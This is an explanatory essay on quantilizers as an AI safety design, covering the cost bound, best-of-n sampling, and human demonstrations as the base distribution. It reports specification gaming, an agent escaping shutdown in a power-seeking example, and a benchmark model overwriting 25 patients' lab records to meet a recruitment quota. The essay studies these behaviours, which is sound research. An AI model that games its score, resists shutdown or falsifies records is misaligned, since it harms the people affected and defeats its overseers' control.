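# Choosing and Trusting the Base Distribution of a Quantilizer

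## What a quantilizer is and what it takes from its base distribution

A quantilizer is a design for an artificial agent that picks at random among its better options instead of always taking the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2015 while a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, and presented it at a workshop of the AAAI conference in 2016. The agent needs a score for ranking actions and a base distribution, γ (gamma), which is a probability distribution describing how often a more trusted source, such as a person, would take each action. The agent uses the score to favour useful actions while staying close to the familiar ones in the base. Taylor proved a limit on how much more harm the agent can do, on average, than its base would. Because this limit is relative to the base, the agent's safety depends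 heavily on where γ comes from.

### Why maximizing a score is risky

An agent ranks actions by a measure its designers write down or train, and that measure is nearly always a stand-in for what they want. Call the measure the proxy score, U, and what the designers want the true value, V. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, gives the example of a system tasked with winning money on the stock market. Its score counts profit but not market crashes, so a plan that crashes the market ranks above one that doesn't if it earns slightly more.

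*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several cases of specification gaming: a program for a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same boost and never finished the race, and simulated walkers evolved for speed grew large legs and fell over. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Taylor et al. (2016), explains that a system optimizing a function of some variables will often push the variables left out of that function to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about.

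There is also a statistical reason, which requires no ingenuity from the agent. Suppose every score is the true value plus some error. The option with the highest score probably got there partly because it is good and partly because its score is too high, and the largest overestimate grows as the agent searches more options. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item. They prove that, for a broad class of selection methods, the true value either moves in one direction throughout as selection gets stricter or changes direction exactly once. In practice, the change is from rising to falling. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found this pattern on a set of school mathematics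 problems. They had language models write N answers to each problem and kept the one that a learned scorer rated highest. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the scores of the chosen answers stayed high.

A wrong answer in school mathematics does little damage, but over-optimizing a score can do real harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether it is harmful or merely useless depends on how often the score makes very large errors. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, set out conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a fixed, outcome-based objective leads to catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. For example,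 a humanoid robot running on an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, because it lacks the skill to do anything worse.

The world may not meet those conditions, but quantilization relies on the same asymmetry. Marklund and colleagues also prove that an agent limited to the right degree both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. A quantilizer limits how far the agent may depart from the base distribution.

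### The definition

Fix a fraction q, greater than 0 and at most 1. Rank all the actions by U. Go down the list from the top, adding up the base probabilities, until they come to q. Then draw one action at random from this top portion, in the proportions that the actions have under γ. An agent that does this is a q-quantilizer. If Q(a) is the probability that it takes action a, then:

- Q(a) = γ(a)/q, if a lies wholly inside the top portion
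- Q(a) = 0, if a lies wholly below it

An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability remains.

The "top 10%" means 10% of the base's probability, not 10% of the items on the list. An agent might think of a billion schemes, but if a person would try one of them only once in a million decisions, together they make up a millionth of the distribution's probability. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a maximizer over everything the base could do.

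An older idea for restraining an agent is satisficing, which means accepting any action that is good enough. Taylor et al. point out that if a capable system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% reliability, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as physically possible, which meets the requirement. A satisficer does not favor ordinary plans over extreme ones that also meet the requirement, but a quantilizer does, because it draws plans in proportion to how common they are under γ.

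Take four plans, the last of them dangerous:

| Plan | Base probability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 |
| C | 0.199 | 3 |
| D (dangerous) | 0.001 | 100 |

A maximizer picks D every time. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top 0.1 of base probability, ranked by score. D accounts for 0.001 of that and C for the other 0.099, so the agent picks D with probability 0.001/0.1, or 1%, and C with probability 99%. Scores affect only the ranking, and the base distribution sets how often each top-ranked action is picked, so the result would be the same whether D scored 4 or a million.

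Now suppose that A, B and C are truly worth what they score and that D is worth nothing. Varying q gives:

| q | Chance of picking D | Expected proxy score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.80 | 1.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 2.59 | 2.39 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 3.97 | 2.97 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 12.70 | 2.70 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 100 | 0 |

The last column rises and then falls, as in the experiments on language models. Someone who watched only the proxy score would see it improve with every row. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of their own environment, criticizes quantilization because adjusting its setting seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until a failure that may come suddenly.

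### The cost bound and its proof

Let c(a) be the harm an action a does that the proxy score leaves out. The only assumption about c is that it is never negative. Taylor's guarantee is that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of drawing an action straight from γ.

The first step is to show that no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was under the base:

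Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

By definition, the agent takes each action a above the cut-off with probability γ(a)/q and never takes an action below it. The cut-off action and those above it have a total base probability of at least q, because the cut-off is where the running total reaches q. Their base probabilities divided by q therefore add up to at least 1. The agent's probabilities add up to exactly 1, so the probability left for the cut-off action is at most γ(a)/q.

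The second step is to multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all the actions:

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a)

The left side is the agent's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected cost. The costs must be non-negative because multiplying by a negative cost would reverse the inequality.

So a 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most a hundred times. If plan D does 1,000 units of harm and the other plans do none, the expected harm is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 for the base, 10 for the 0.1-quantilizer and 1,000 for the maximizer. The 0.1-quantilizer reaches its limit because the top-ranked plan does all the harm. If plan A did all the harm instead, the quantilizer would do none.

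The bound holds for every non-negative cost function c, so designers don't need to know c. Unlike a list of forbidden actions, it covers harms they never thought of. Quantilizing also achieves the highest expected score of any strategy that satisfies the bound for every cost function. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains why. If a strategy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base does, it breaks the bound when all the cost lies in that action. Any strategy that is safe against every cost function must therefore keep each action's probability within 1/q times its base probability. Under that cap, the expected score is highest when the best actions get as much probability as the cap allows and the rest get none, which is what a quantilizer does.

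A quantilizer's performance guarantee, however, depends on the assumption that hidden effects are only ever harmful. Suppose that half of the base's actions have an unseen benefit of 1,000 and half have an unseen harm of 1,000, so the base breaks even on average. An agent whose score happens to favour the harmful half keeps the harms and loses the benefits that offset them. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be unboundedly good as well as unboundedly bad, and we know only that the base's average is tolerable, no quantilizer with q below 1 has any guaranteed level of performance, whereas plain imitation of the base does. The cost bound still holds in such a case, but the base's expected cost, counting harms alone, is already large.

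### Density ratio, KL divergence and best-of-n

The quantity in the first step of the proof is called the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an action is under one distribution than under another. For plan D it is 0.01/0.001 = 10, and for plan C it is 0.99/0.199, or about 5. A q-quantilizer keeps every action's density ratio, relative to its base distribution, at or below 1/q.

Most work on language models instead measures distance from the base by the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the actions that the new agent takes. For the 0.1-quantilizer it is 0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln 4.97, or about 1.61. The usual training objective is expected score minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence.

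KL divergence averages the log of the density ratio over the agent's choices, so it can be small even when one plan's ratio is large. Suppose an agent copies the base except that it picks plan D 10% of the time, which gives D a density ratio of 100. Its KL divergence is only 0.1 × ln 100 + 0.9 × ln 0.901, or about 0.37. That is less than a quarter of the quantilizer's figure, though this agent is ten times as likely as the quantilizer to pick the dangerous plan. Huang and colleagues point out that an agent trained with a KL penalty can have density ratios that grow exponentially with the score, and the difference between limiting KL divergence and limiting the density ratio matters most when the score's errors have heavy tails.

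Exact quantilization requires the cutoff where the top fraction q begins. In practice, people usually use best-of-n sampling, which draws n actions from the base and keeps the one with the highest score. This approximates a quantilizer with q = 1/n. In the four-plan example, best-of-10 returns plan D whenever D is among the ten draws, which has probability 1 − 0.999^10, or 0.996%, compared with 1% for the quantilizer.

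The agreement on D follows from a cap on how likely best-of-n is to return any given action. Best-of-n can only return an action it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given action at least once in n draws is at most n times its base probability. This is the same kind of cap as the quantilizer's, with n in place of 1/q, so the cost bound follows as before.

The two methods differ somewhat for the other plans. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact formula for the probability that best-of-n picks a given action: the probability that a base draw scores no higher than the action, raised to the nth power, minus the probability that a draw scores strictly lower, also raised to the nth power. For plan C and n = 10, that is 0.999^10 − 0.8^10, or 88%. Nearly all of the remainder goes to plan B, which the quantilizer never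 picks, because best-of-n has a softer cut-off. The gap widens at extreme settings, where best-of-1,000 picks the dangerous plan 63% of the time and a 0.001-quantilizer always picks it.

Many earlier papers used the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n for the KL divergence of best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues also showed that this formula is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be much lower. For n = 10 the formula gives 1.40, but the actual divergence in the four-plan example is about 1.22.

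Best-of-n does well by the usual measure, which is the expected score a method reaches for a given KL divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the highest such score that any method could reach. On a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-n came close to that limit, while two standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. These results concern how efficiently a method raises the score, and if the score is wrong, an efficient method is also efficient at finding its mistakes.

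### What the bound leaves open

The guarantee limits the agent's harm only relative to its base, and it doesn't limit how harmful the base is. If some probability moves from plan A to plan D, so that the base picks D 5% of the time, the 0.1-quantilizer picks D half the time. If the base picks D 10% of the time, the quantilizer always picks it, just as the maximizer does. The guarantee holds in all these cases.

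*Embedded Agency* illustrates the appeal of quantilization with a big heap of apples, only one of them rotten. Someone who picks an apple at random will very likely be fine without inspecting any. It then asks where "trusted" distributions come from. MIRI had already cautioned that quantilization "depends strongly on how we specify the action distribution γ", and that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. When a harm comes only from a particular combination of choices, quantilizing each choice separately can multiply the harm's probability by up to 1/q per choice, so two choices can make it up to 1/q² times as likely as under the base distribution.

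The examples in the announcement show how much a quantilizer's safety depends on γ. A system with the task of curing cancer could lower cancer rates by spreading some other fatal disease, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do so if γ makes that plan very rare. It is also unlikely to hand its work over to a maximizer if γ makes that rare. The base also has to be useful, because an action with base probability zero keeps probability zero, however good it is. According to Taylor et al., the main problem with quantilizers is that one distribution must meet both demands: a random draw from its top 1% must be likely to solve the task, and a random draw from the whole distribution must still be safe. A base of harmless idling would not solve the task, and a base made up of everything a capable agent could do would not be safe. The candidates in between are records of what people do, models that imitate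 a trusted person, language models pretrained on human text, and the policies or default behaviour of systems already in use.

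## How safe the base distribution has to be

A designer choosing among these sources needs to know how rare dangerous actions must be under the base distribution γ. Let the danger probability, p, be the chance that a single draw from γ is dangerous. If each dangerous action has a cost of 1 and every other action a cost of 0, the cost bound implies that a q-quantilizer picks a dangerous action with probability at most p/q.

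### What selection does to a rare danger

The limit p/q is a worst case, and the exact figure depends on how the dangerous actions score. Let f be the fraction of them, weighted by base probability, that lands in the top q. Dangerous actions then have a total base probability of p × f inside the top portion, and the quantilizer scales up everything in that portion by 1/q. So:

chance of picking a dangerous action = (p/q) × f

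Take p = 10^-5, or one draw in 100,000, and q = 0.01:

| How the dangerous actions score | f | Chance that the agent picks one |
|---|---|---|
| All below the top 1% | 0 | 0 |
| No relation between danger and score | 0.01 | 10^-5 |
| A tenth of them in the top 1% | 0.1 | 10^-4 |
| All in the top 1% | 1 | 10^-3 |

If danger is unrelated to score, 1% of the dangerous actions land in the top 1%, and selection doesn't change the risk. If all the dangerous actions land in the top 1%, selection multiplies the risk by 100. A quantilizer usually makes clumsy mistakes rarer, because a plan that goes wrong through a mistyped command tends to score badly. The worrying plans are the ones that score well because they do something terrible.

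Lowering q doesn't always increase the risk. Suppose the dangerous actions all score in the top 1% and are spread evenly through it. Moving from q = 0.01 to q = 0.001 then excludes nine-tenths of them, and the agent's chance of picking one stays at 10^-3. It would rise to 10^-2 only if they were all in the top 0.1%.

### Why dangerous plans may score high

One argument for a high f is that an agent that keeps running and holds resources can reach more outcomes than one that doesn't, so it has a better chance of reaching whatever the score rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once to a ghost, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Three different scores can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and in four of them a fruit scores highest,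 so the player has to survive to reach the best outcome.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" proves that the tendency to favour survival doesn't depend on maximizing. It also holds for satisficers, best-of-n and quantilizers, provided that the base distribution gives every outcome the same probability. If survival offers n times as many outcomes as death, then at least n times as many ways of reshuffling the scores among the outcomes lead the quantilizer to favour survival as lead it to favour death.

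This does not prove that f is high. In the Pac-Man example, Pac-Man already survives two-thirds of the time under a uniform base, and does the same under the quantilizer, averaged over the six assignments. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result extends to any base in which each power-preserving outcome is at least as likely as each of the others. A base chosen for safety should instead make power grabs much rarer than ordinary behaviour.

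Such a base helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. Suppose it accepts shutdown 99% of the time and takes each of two escape routes 0.5% of the time. Assign three different scores to these outcomes in all six ways, and let q = 0.01:

- In two assignments shutdown comes top, and the agent always accepts it.
- In two, both escape routes outrank shutdown, and the agent always escapes.
- In two, shutdown comes second, and the agent escapes half the time.

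If the base escapes 1% of the time, a quantilizer with an arbitrary score escapes 50% of the time on average at q = 0.01 and 5% at q = 0.1. In both cases f, the fraction of the base's escape probability that falls in the top portion, averages one half. A rare option enters the top portion whenever it outscores the single usual outcome, which happens half the time under an arbitrary score. If the base's safe behaviour were more varied, some of it would score well and displace escape routes from the top portion. But real scores aren't arbitrary, and if escaping helps with most tasks, f will be above one half.

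Rule-breaking plans can score high simply because no honest plan meets the target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with ethical, legal or safety rules. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day. The database holds 55 patients, but only 30 qualify. The other 25 have a lab result just above the cut-off, and the agent can edit the records. One model treated the 25 results as probable data entry errors and overwrote them all.

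If the score in that scenario is the number of invitations, no honest plan scores above 30, and every plan that meets the quota breaks the rules. A 0.05-quantilizer would then falsify the records every time if its base distribution falsifies them in one attempt out of 20. In a 2026 revision of the benchmark, the rate of rule-breaking across 12 models ranged from 0% to 62.8% of runs, and most of the models broke rules in at least 25%. Li and colleagues don't offer these rates as estimates of behaviour in ordinary use, because the scenarios are designed to create the conflict.

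In many tasks, an agent can improve its score honestly. *CoffeeBench* (2026) places language-model agents in a simulated economy where they run competing coffee roasters. When told only to maximize net income, none of them traded with its rival or even sent it a message. *CoffeeBench* then gave the agents revenue and income targets higher than any model had reached without a target, and threatened to replace them if they missed. The agents' behavior without targets is evidence that a profit score need not push agents into misconduct. But this evidence covers only the plans the agents chose, and a deal with the rival might still have scored higher than all of them.

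So f probably varies a lot from task to task. Because it is hard to know in advance for harms that nobody has thought of, a cautious designer will assume f = 1.

### A danger budget for many decisions

An agent in use makes many decisions. Say it makes N of them, and its designers will tolerate a total probability δ (delta) that it ever takes a dangerous action. The chance of at least one dangerous action is no more than the sum of the chances at each decision, whether or not the decisions are independent. With f = 1 that sum is N × p/q. Keeping it below δ requires:

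p ≤ qδ/N

For a million decisions, a 1% tolerance and q = 0.01, p must be at most 0.01 × 0.01/10^6 = 10^-10. A person who makes 100 decisions a day makes a million in about 27 years. With p = 10^-10, they would take a dangerous action about once every 270,000 years.

Changing one number at a time shows where the strictness comes from:

| Setting | Largest acceptable p |
|---|---|
| q = 0.01, N = 10^6, δ = 1% | 10^-10 |
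| Same, but q = 0.1 | 10^-9 |
| Same, but q = 1 (pure imitation) | 10^-8 |
| Same, but N = 1,000 | 10^-7 |
| Same, but N = 1 | 10^-4 |

Even an agent that copied the base exactly would need p ≤ 10^-8, so most of the difficulty comes from the number of decisions, and selection adds only a factor of 100. If danger and score are unrelated, the quantilizer's base only has to be as safe as the imitator's. A base with p = 10^-5 reaches the 1% tolerance after 1,000 decisions if danger and score are unrelated, and after ten if the dangerous actions all score high.

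The danger probability can also differ between situations, and the budget applies to the sum. With q = 0.01, a single decision for which p = 10^-4 uses up the entire 1%. So a base that is extremely safe in routine situations can still fail because of a few hazardous ones. Direct testing doesn't come close to establishing probabilities this low. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs of Li and colleagues' benchmark, but the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate was still about 9%.

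### Treating a whole plan as one action

Designers can reduce N, the number of draws from the base, by having the agent draw and rank complete plans. With N = 1, p has to be below 10^-4 instead of 10^-10. Most of this gain isn't real, because p is now the probability that a whole plan, perhaps a million steps long, contains something dangerous. If each step carries a small, independent risk, the plan's risk is about a million times the step's, so each step's risk still has to be below 10^-10.

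The protection against harmful combinations does change. Taylor imagined a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute, where the base does each half the time. Another computer happens to record the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million trades, runs the result as a program. A trader whose choices encode dangerous code makes each trade at most twice as often as the base would, so a limit on each decision doesn't prevent this. The complete sequence has a probability of one in 2^1,000,000 under the base, and a limit on whole sequences keeps it about that unlikely.

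Selecting over decisions jointly improves the score less than selecting at each one separately. Suppose an agent chooses two numbers between 0 and 1, one per decision. The base distribution is uniform, and the score is the sum of the two numbers. An agent that draws from the top eighth at each decision always chooses two numbers above 0.875. Under the base, this happens once in 64 tries, so if that combination is harmful, the agent has made it 64 times as likely. An agent that draws from the top eighth of *pairs* makes it only eight times as likely. Its average score is 1.67, compared with 1.875 for separate selection and 1 for the base.

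Over a million such decisions, selecting from the top 1% at each step nearly doubles the base's total, while selecting from the top 1% of whole sequences raises it by about 0.15%, because luck evens out over a long sequence. Selecting among real plans may help more, since one good strategy can improve every step at once. But where the steps are mostly independent, whole-plan selection is close to plain imitation.

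### Carey's k-adequate demonstrations

Counting actions as dangerous or harmless ignores how much damage they do and how much good the rest achieve. Carey works with values instead, splitting the true value of an action into the proxy score and an unstated remainder, I:

V(a) = U(a) + I(a)

A base distribution is *k-adequate* if the average of I under it is at least −k. The idea is that a good teacher may leave things out of the score but must then get them right when demonstrating the task, like a driving instructor who forgets to mention pedestrians but still avoids them.

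Suppose I never exceeds zero, so that hidden effects are only ever harmful. Then −I is a non-negative cost, its average under the base is at most k, and the cost bound holds the quantilizer's average to k/q. This gives a guaranteed performance, where E_Q is the average over the quantilizer's choices:

E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q

A smaller q raises the first term on the right and increases the penalty, so the formula can be used to choose q. Take the four-plan example again, but suppose the designers don't know which plans hide losses, only that the losses average at most k under the base:

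| k | Best q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 1 (imitation) | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 (imitation) | −0.20 |

Less selection is worth doing when the base is less trustworthy. Getting k wrong can also greatly reduce the guarantee. If the designers choose q = 0.2 because they believe that k is 0.1, but it is actually 1, the guarantee falls from 2.99 to −1.5.

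### Acting only when the guarantee is positive

With k = 2, even imitation might do more harm than good, and the agent would do better to do nothing. Taylor analysed a version of the problem in which the agent can do nothing, which is worth zero, and the designers know only that the score's average error under γ is at most k. The agent chooses whether and how to act so as to maximise its guaranteed value, which is the lowest true value consistent with that limit. Taylor showed that the best choice is a quantilizer for some q if any quantilizer has a positive guaranteed value, and doing nothing otherwise.

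The agent acts when some q gives a positive guarantee, which happens exactly when k is smaller than the base distribution's average score, counting negative scores as zero. For the four plans that average is 1.80, so the agent acts if k is below 1.80.

If all the hidden loss comes from rare catastrophes, k is the danger probability p times the size of the loss. Suppose a catastrophe causes a loss of a billion units on the scale where plan C is worth 3. A base with p = 10^-10 then has k = 0.1, and selecting from its top fifth is worthwhile. At p = 10^-9 the agent should only imitate the base, and at p = 2 × 10^-9 it shouldn't act at all.

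The rule makes sense only where doing nothing is safe. A system halfway through an operation or steering a moving car can't safely do nothing, so it would need some other fallback to compare against.

### Where the guarantee gives out

Carey proves that a strategy's possible loss is unlimited if it gives any probability to an action the base never takes. However bad such an action is, it contributes nothing to the base's average loss, so demonstrations can be adequate without providing any evidence about it. This affects a common way of combining imitation with optimization, maximizing a weighted sum of the two. When actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, each exact action has base probability zero, so a method that settles on one can have unlimited loss.

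A true quantilizer only takes actions that the base distribution could also take. A trained approximation might take other actions, and the quantilizers in Carey's experiments were networks trained on samples of human play.

The guarantee also weakens if hidden effects can be good, because large hidden benefits in one part of the base can mask large harms in another. If the hidden effect I can be as high as b, the guarantee drops by a further (1/q − 1) × b. With q = 0.01, each unit of possible hidden benefit lowers the guarantee by 99 units. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing the score or imitating the base, never from anything in between.

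If hidden harms and hidden benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only imitation keeps its guarantee. Carey's proof of this doesn't rely on exotic actions. Any other strategy takes some action more often than the base does and another less often. If the first has a hidden harm and the second a hidden benefit, and the two cancel out under the base, the strategy produces a net loss. In the four-plan example, the 0.1-quantilizer picks plan C about five times as often as the base and never picks plan B. If C has a hidden harm that B's hidden benefit offsets under the base, the quantilizer incurs about five times the base's expected harm and gets none of the benefit. This loss doesn't depend on plan D, the dangerous one, and scaling up both hidden effects makes it arbitrarily large.

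Taylor raised a related worry about ordinary human behaviour. MIRI's announcement lists, among the weaknesses of quantilizers, cases where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Making a phone call five minutes late, for example, can change who meets whom and have large effects years later. If ordinary actions split evenly between hidden benefits and hidden harms of 1,000, as in the earlier example, the base's expected harm is 500. The bound for a 0.01-quantilizer is then 50,000, which is useless because no action does more than 1,000 units of harm.

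The damage depends on whether the score is related to the hidden effects. If it isn't, the top-scoring actions split evenly between good and bad, and the quantilizer also has no net gain or loss from them. But if the split shifts only slightly, to 51% harmful and 49% beneficial, the average loss is 20 units, which would outweigh every gain in the four-plan example.

Much depends on who can foresee an action's distant effects. If nobody can, they cancel out of each action's expected value, and one ordinary phone call is about as good as another. Taylor was concerned about a superintelligent agent that could tell which call leads to disaster. Such an agent would rank ordinary actions partly by their distant consequences for the score, without examining their consequences for anything else. Taylor left open how serious this would be in practice.

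Taylor's paper suggests a narrower aim, called "targeted-impact" quantilization. As MIRI describes it, designers require the agent to have low impact only within a restricted domain that they specify. Side effects outside that domain would then no longer add to the base distribution's expected cost, but the method would not limit the harm the agent did there.

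## Human demonstrations as the base

The first candidate for γ is human behaviour. MIRI's announcement suggests weighting each action by how likely a person is to take it.

### The track record of ordinary decisions

People have a longer safety record than any machine. Suppose that each of 8 billion people makes 100 decisions a day, or about 3 × 10^14 decisions a year in total. None of these has ended civilization. If n trials produce no failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so one year of human decisions puts the chance that a given decision ends civilization below about 10^-14. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that makes a million decisions can keep its total risk within 1% if the probability of a dangerous action under the base distribution is at most 10^-10 per decision. For harms of this size, human decisions seem to be safer than this limit by a factor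 of 10,000. The record somewhat overstates human safety, because no one would have survived to record a failure.

People also do harm in familiar ways. Police, courts, auditors and insurers have long experience with fraud, theft and carelessness, but none with plans that no person would think of. A quantilizer can regularly choose a harmful kind of plan only if people already use that kind fairly often.

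However, most of those 3 × 10^14 decisions couldn't have ended civilization however badly they went. A filing clerk's worst possible choice, for example, would only lose some files. For an agent that could do enormous damage, the relevant record is the much shorter one of people who could do the same. If such people have made 10,000 comparable decisions without disaster, the upper limit on the chance of disaster per decision is 3 in 10,000, which is far too high for an agent in long use. The track record is therefore strong evidence of safety for an agent with a clerk's access, but weak evidence if the agent has as much power as a head of government.

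### Which people, under which instructions

Designers who want a human base have to decide whose behaviour to use. Suppose one person in 10,000 would sabotage the task at every opportunity. If the designers use one randomly chosen person as the base for every decision, the chance that this person is a saboteur is 1 in 10,000, however many decisions the agent makes. If the agent instead draws a new person for each decision, it draws a saboteur about 100 times in a million decisions, even without selecting for high scores. With q = 0.01 and sabotage that scores well, this rises to about 10,000 times.

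Without selection, the expected number of sabotaged decisions is the same with one demonstrator as with 10,000, because a sole demonstrator who was a saboteur would spoil all million decisions. The choice therefore matters little for small harms that add up, but one person is much safer when the harm only has to happen once. Designers can also vet one person more thoroughly than 10,000. The advantage of a crowd is that its decisions vary, which gives the quantilizer different options to select from by score.

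The instructions people are given also affect what they demonstrate. A salesperson told to win a contest behaves differently from the same salesperson told to look after the customers. It also matters whether people are acting or only proposing. Asking people to list plans is an easy way to collect many of them, but someone asked for a thousand ways to raise money will include jokes and crimes that they would never carry out. Society has survived what people do, but that is little evidence that everything they might list is safe.

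The base must also take account of what the person could see. Suppose a driver brakes when a child runs into the road and otherwise keeps going, and the base records only that the driver brakes 1% of the time, not the view of the road. This base contains only ordinary human actions, but it is deadly because a car that draws its actions from it would keep going 99% of the time, even with a child ahead.

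### When the person is too predictable

Adding more of what the person saw makes the base safer but also narrower. This is an objection to learning γ from one individual, because a very good predictor with full information about the person and the situation could predict the person's action with near certainty. If the usual action has probability 1 − ε, all the others together have probability ε, and a q-quantilizer can raise that to at most ε/q. With ε = 0.001 and q = 0.1, the agent does what the person would have done at least 99% of the time, so it is hardly more useful than an imitator.

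Stricter selection makes a difference, but at q = 0.001 the agent may choose entirely from the last thousandth of the distribution, which contains the person's slips and odd impulses as well as any better ideas.

A worse predictor would spread its probability more widely, but the spread would reflect the predictor's mistakes more than the person's behaviour. The person could also choose at random on purpose, but they would need a set of plans to choose from, and deciding which plans belong in that set is the original problem again.

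The best reply starts from the fact that people pass over many plans simply because they didn't think of them. Had the person been in a slightly different frame of mind, they might have chosen one of these plans and been content with it. So designers could vary the person's starting state and collect the actions that result. They could change the order of the options in a list, make the room a little warmer or colder, or have the person think of a random word first. If s is a starting state and w(s) is the weight that the designers give it, the base becomes:

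γ(a) = Σ w(s) × P(a | s)

Here P(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a from state s, and the sum runs over all starting states.

This widens the distribution, but the designers must also choose a weight for each starting state. The danger probability p is then a weighted average over those states, so a rare bad state can account for most of it. Suppose one variation in 1,000 makes the person panic, and a panicking person does something dangerous 1% of the time. That alone adds 10^-5 to p, 100,000 times the whole allowance of 10^-10.

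A quantilizer also selects among starting states, because favouring high-scoring actions means favouring the states of mind that produce them. Suppose one random phrase in 100 is something like "whatever it takes", and the person's plans after reading it are more ruthless and outscore all the others. A 0.01-quantilizer would then always act as the person does after reading that phrase, even though the designers meant the phrases to be neutral.

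Some variations are safer than others. Changing the temperature can worsen a person's decision about whether to wear a jacket, because temperature is a reason for or against wearing one. The order of a list usually carries no information about the world, and a careful person who rejects an option as dangerous should reject it in any position. But when the person's judgement is that firm, reordering doesn't change their choice, and the base stays narrow. When reordering does change the choice, the person either had little preference between the options or had overlooked something, and there is much to gain only in the second case.

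The reply therefore works best for open-ended tasks, such as drafting a research plan, where a person could write many sensible plans but writes only one. It works badly for decisions with a single right answer, though an agent that copies a competent person may be enough for those.

### How often trained people make mistakes

Human reliability analysis, a branch of safety engineering, estimates how often people fail at a task, and much of it comes from nuclear power. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) derived error probabilities that they considered adequate for comparing equipment and procedures within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. More recently, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, written for the US Nuclear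 Regulatory Commission (NRC), collected measured error rates from nuclear plants, aviation and laboratory experiments. The table gives some of these rates and a separately published NRC result from the simulator examinations that nuclear operators must take.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Selecting the right control on a panel with similar ones nearby | 7 in 8,058 (0.09%) |
| Carrying out a frequent sequence of tasks without skipping a step | 3 in 3,067 (0.1%) |
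| Critical tasks in operators' simulator examinations | 45 in 4,071 (1.1%) |
| Pilots repeating back a radio message with 5 key items | 3.6% |
| The same, with 11 key items | 11% |
| The same, with 17 key items | 32% |

The first two rows come from the operating records of German nuclear plants and describe trained staff doing familiar work. Xing and colleagues caution that some errors may be missing from the records because someone corrected them in time. The true rate of slips could therefore be higher.

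Even the best error rates, about one in 1,000 steps, are ten million times the allowance of 10^-10. But the allowance covers only dangerous errors, and most errors are harmless. A base with one error per 1,000 steps would meet the allowance if at most one error in ten million were dangerous. If danger is unrelated to the score, the allowance is 10^-8, and up to one error in 100,000 could be dangerous.

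Whether people meet that standard depends on the work. They probably do in an office, but in hazardous industries, human error plays a role in over half of major incidents, according to the Energy Institute's *Estimating human error probabilities in quantitative risk assessment* (2026).

Selecting high-scoring runs screens out many clumsy errors, but it can favour skipped steps because they save time. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and workers skip each one once in 1,000 times. About 2% of their runs then contain a skipped step. If runs are scored on speed, and skipping a step saves more time than working quickly does, every run in the fastest 1% has a skipped step. A 0.01-quantilizer samples only from that 1%, so it would skip a step every time.

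Error rates also vary with circumstances, so an average can hide the situations that matter. In one experiment that Xing and colleagues describe, people carrying out a memorized sequence on a computer lost their place in 2% of cases, rising to 4% after a 3-second interruption and 14% after a 22-second one. In another, experienced technicians measuring voltage and resistance made more errors in the afternoon than in the morning. Errors are also more common in unfamiliar work. A panel of experts estimated that staff would fail to connect a portable generator or pump 8.8% of the time on a sunny day and 16% of the time in a severe accident. A base built from demonstrations in routine conditions would understate the danger of human behaviour in an emergency, when an agent's choices may matter most.

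### Deliberate harm

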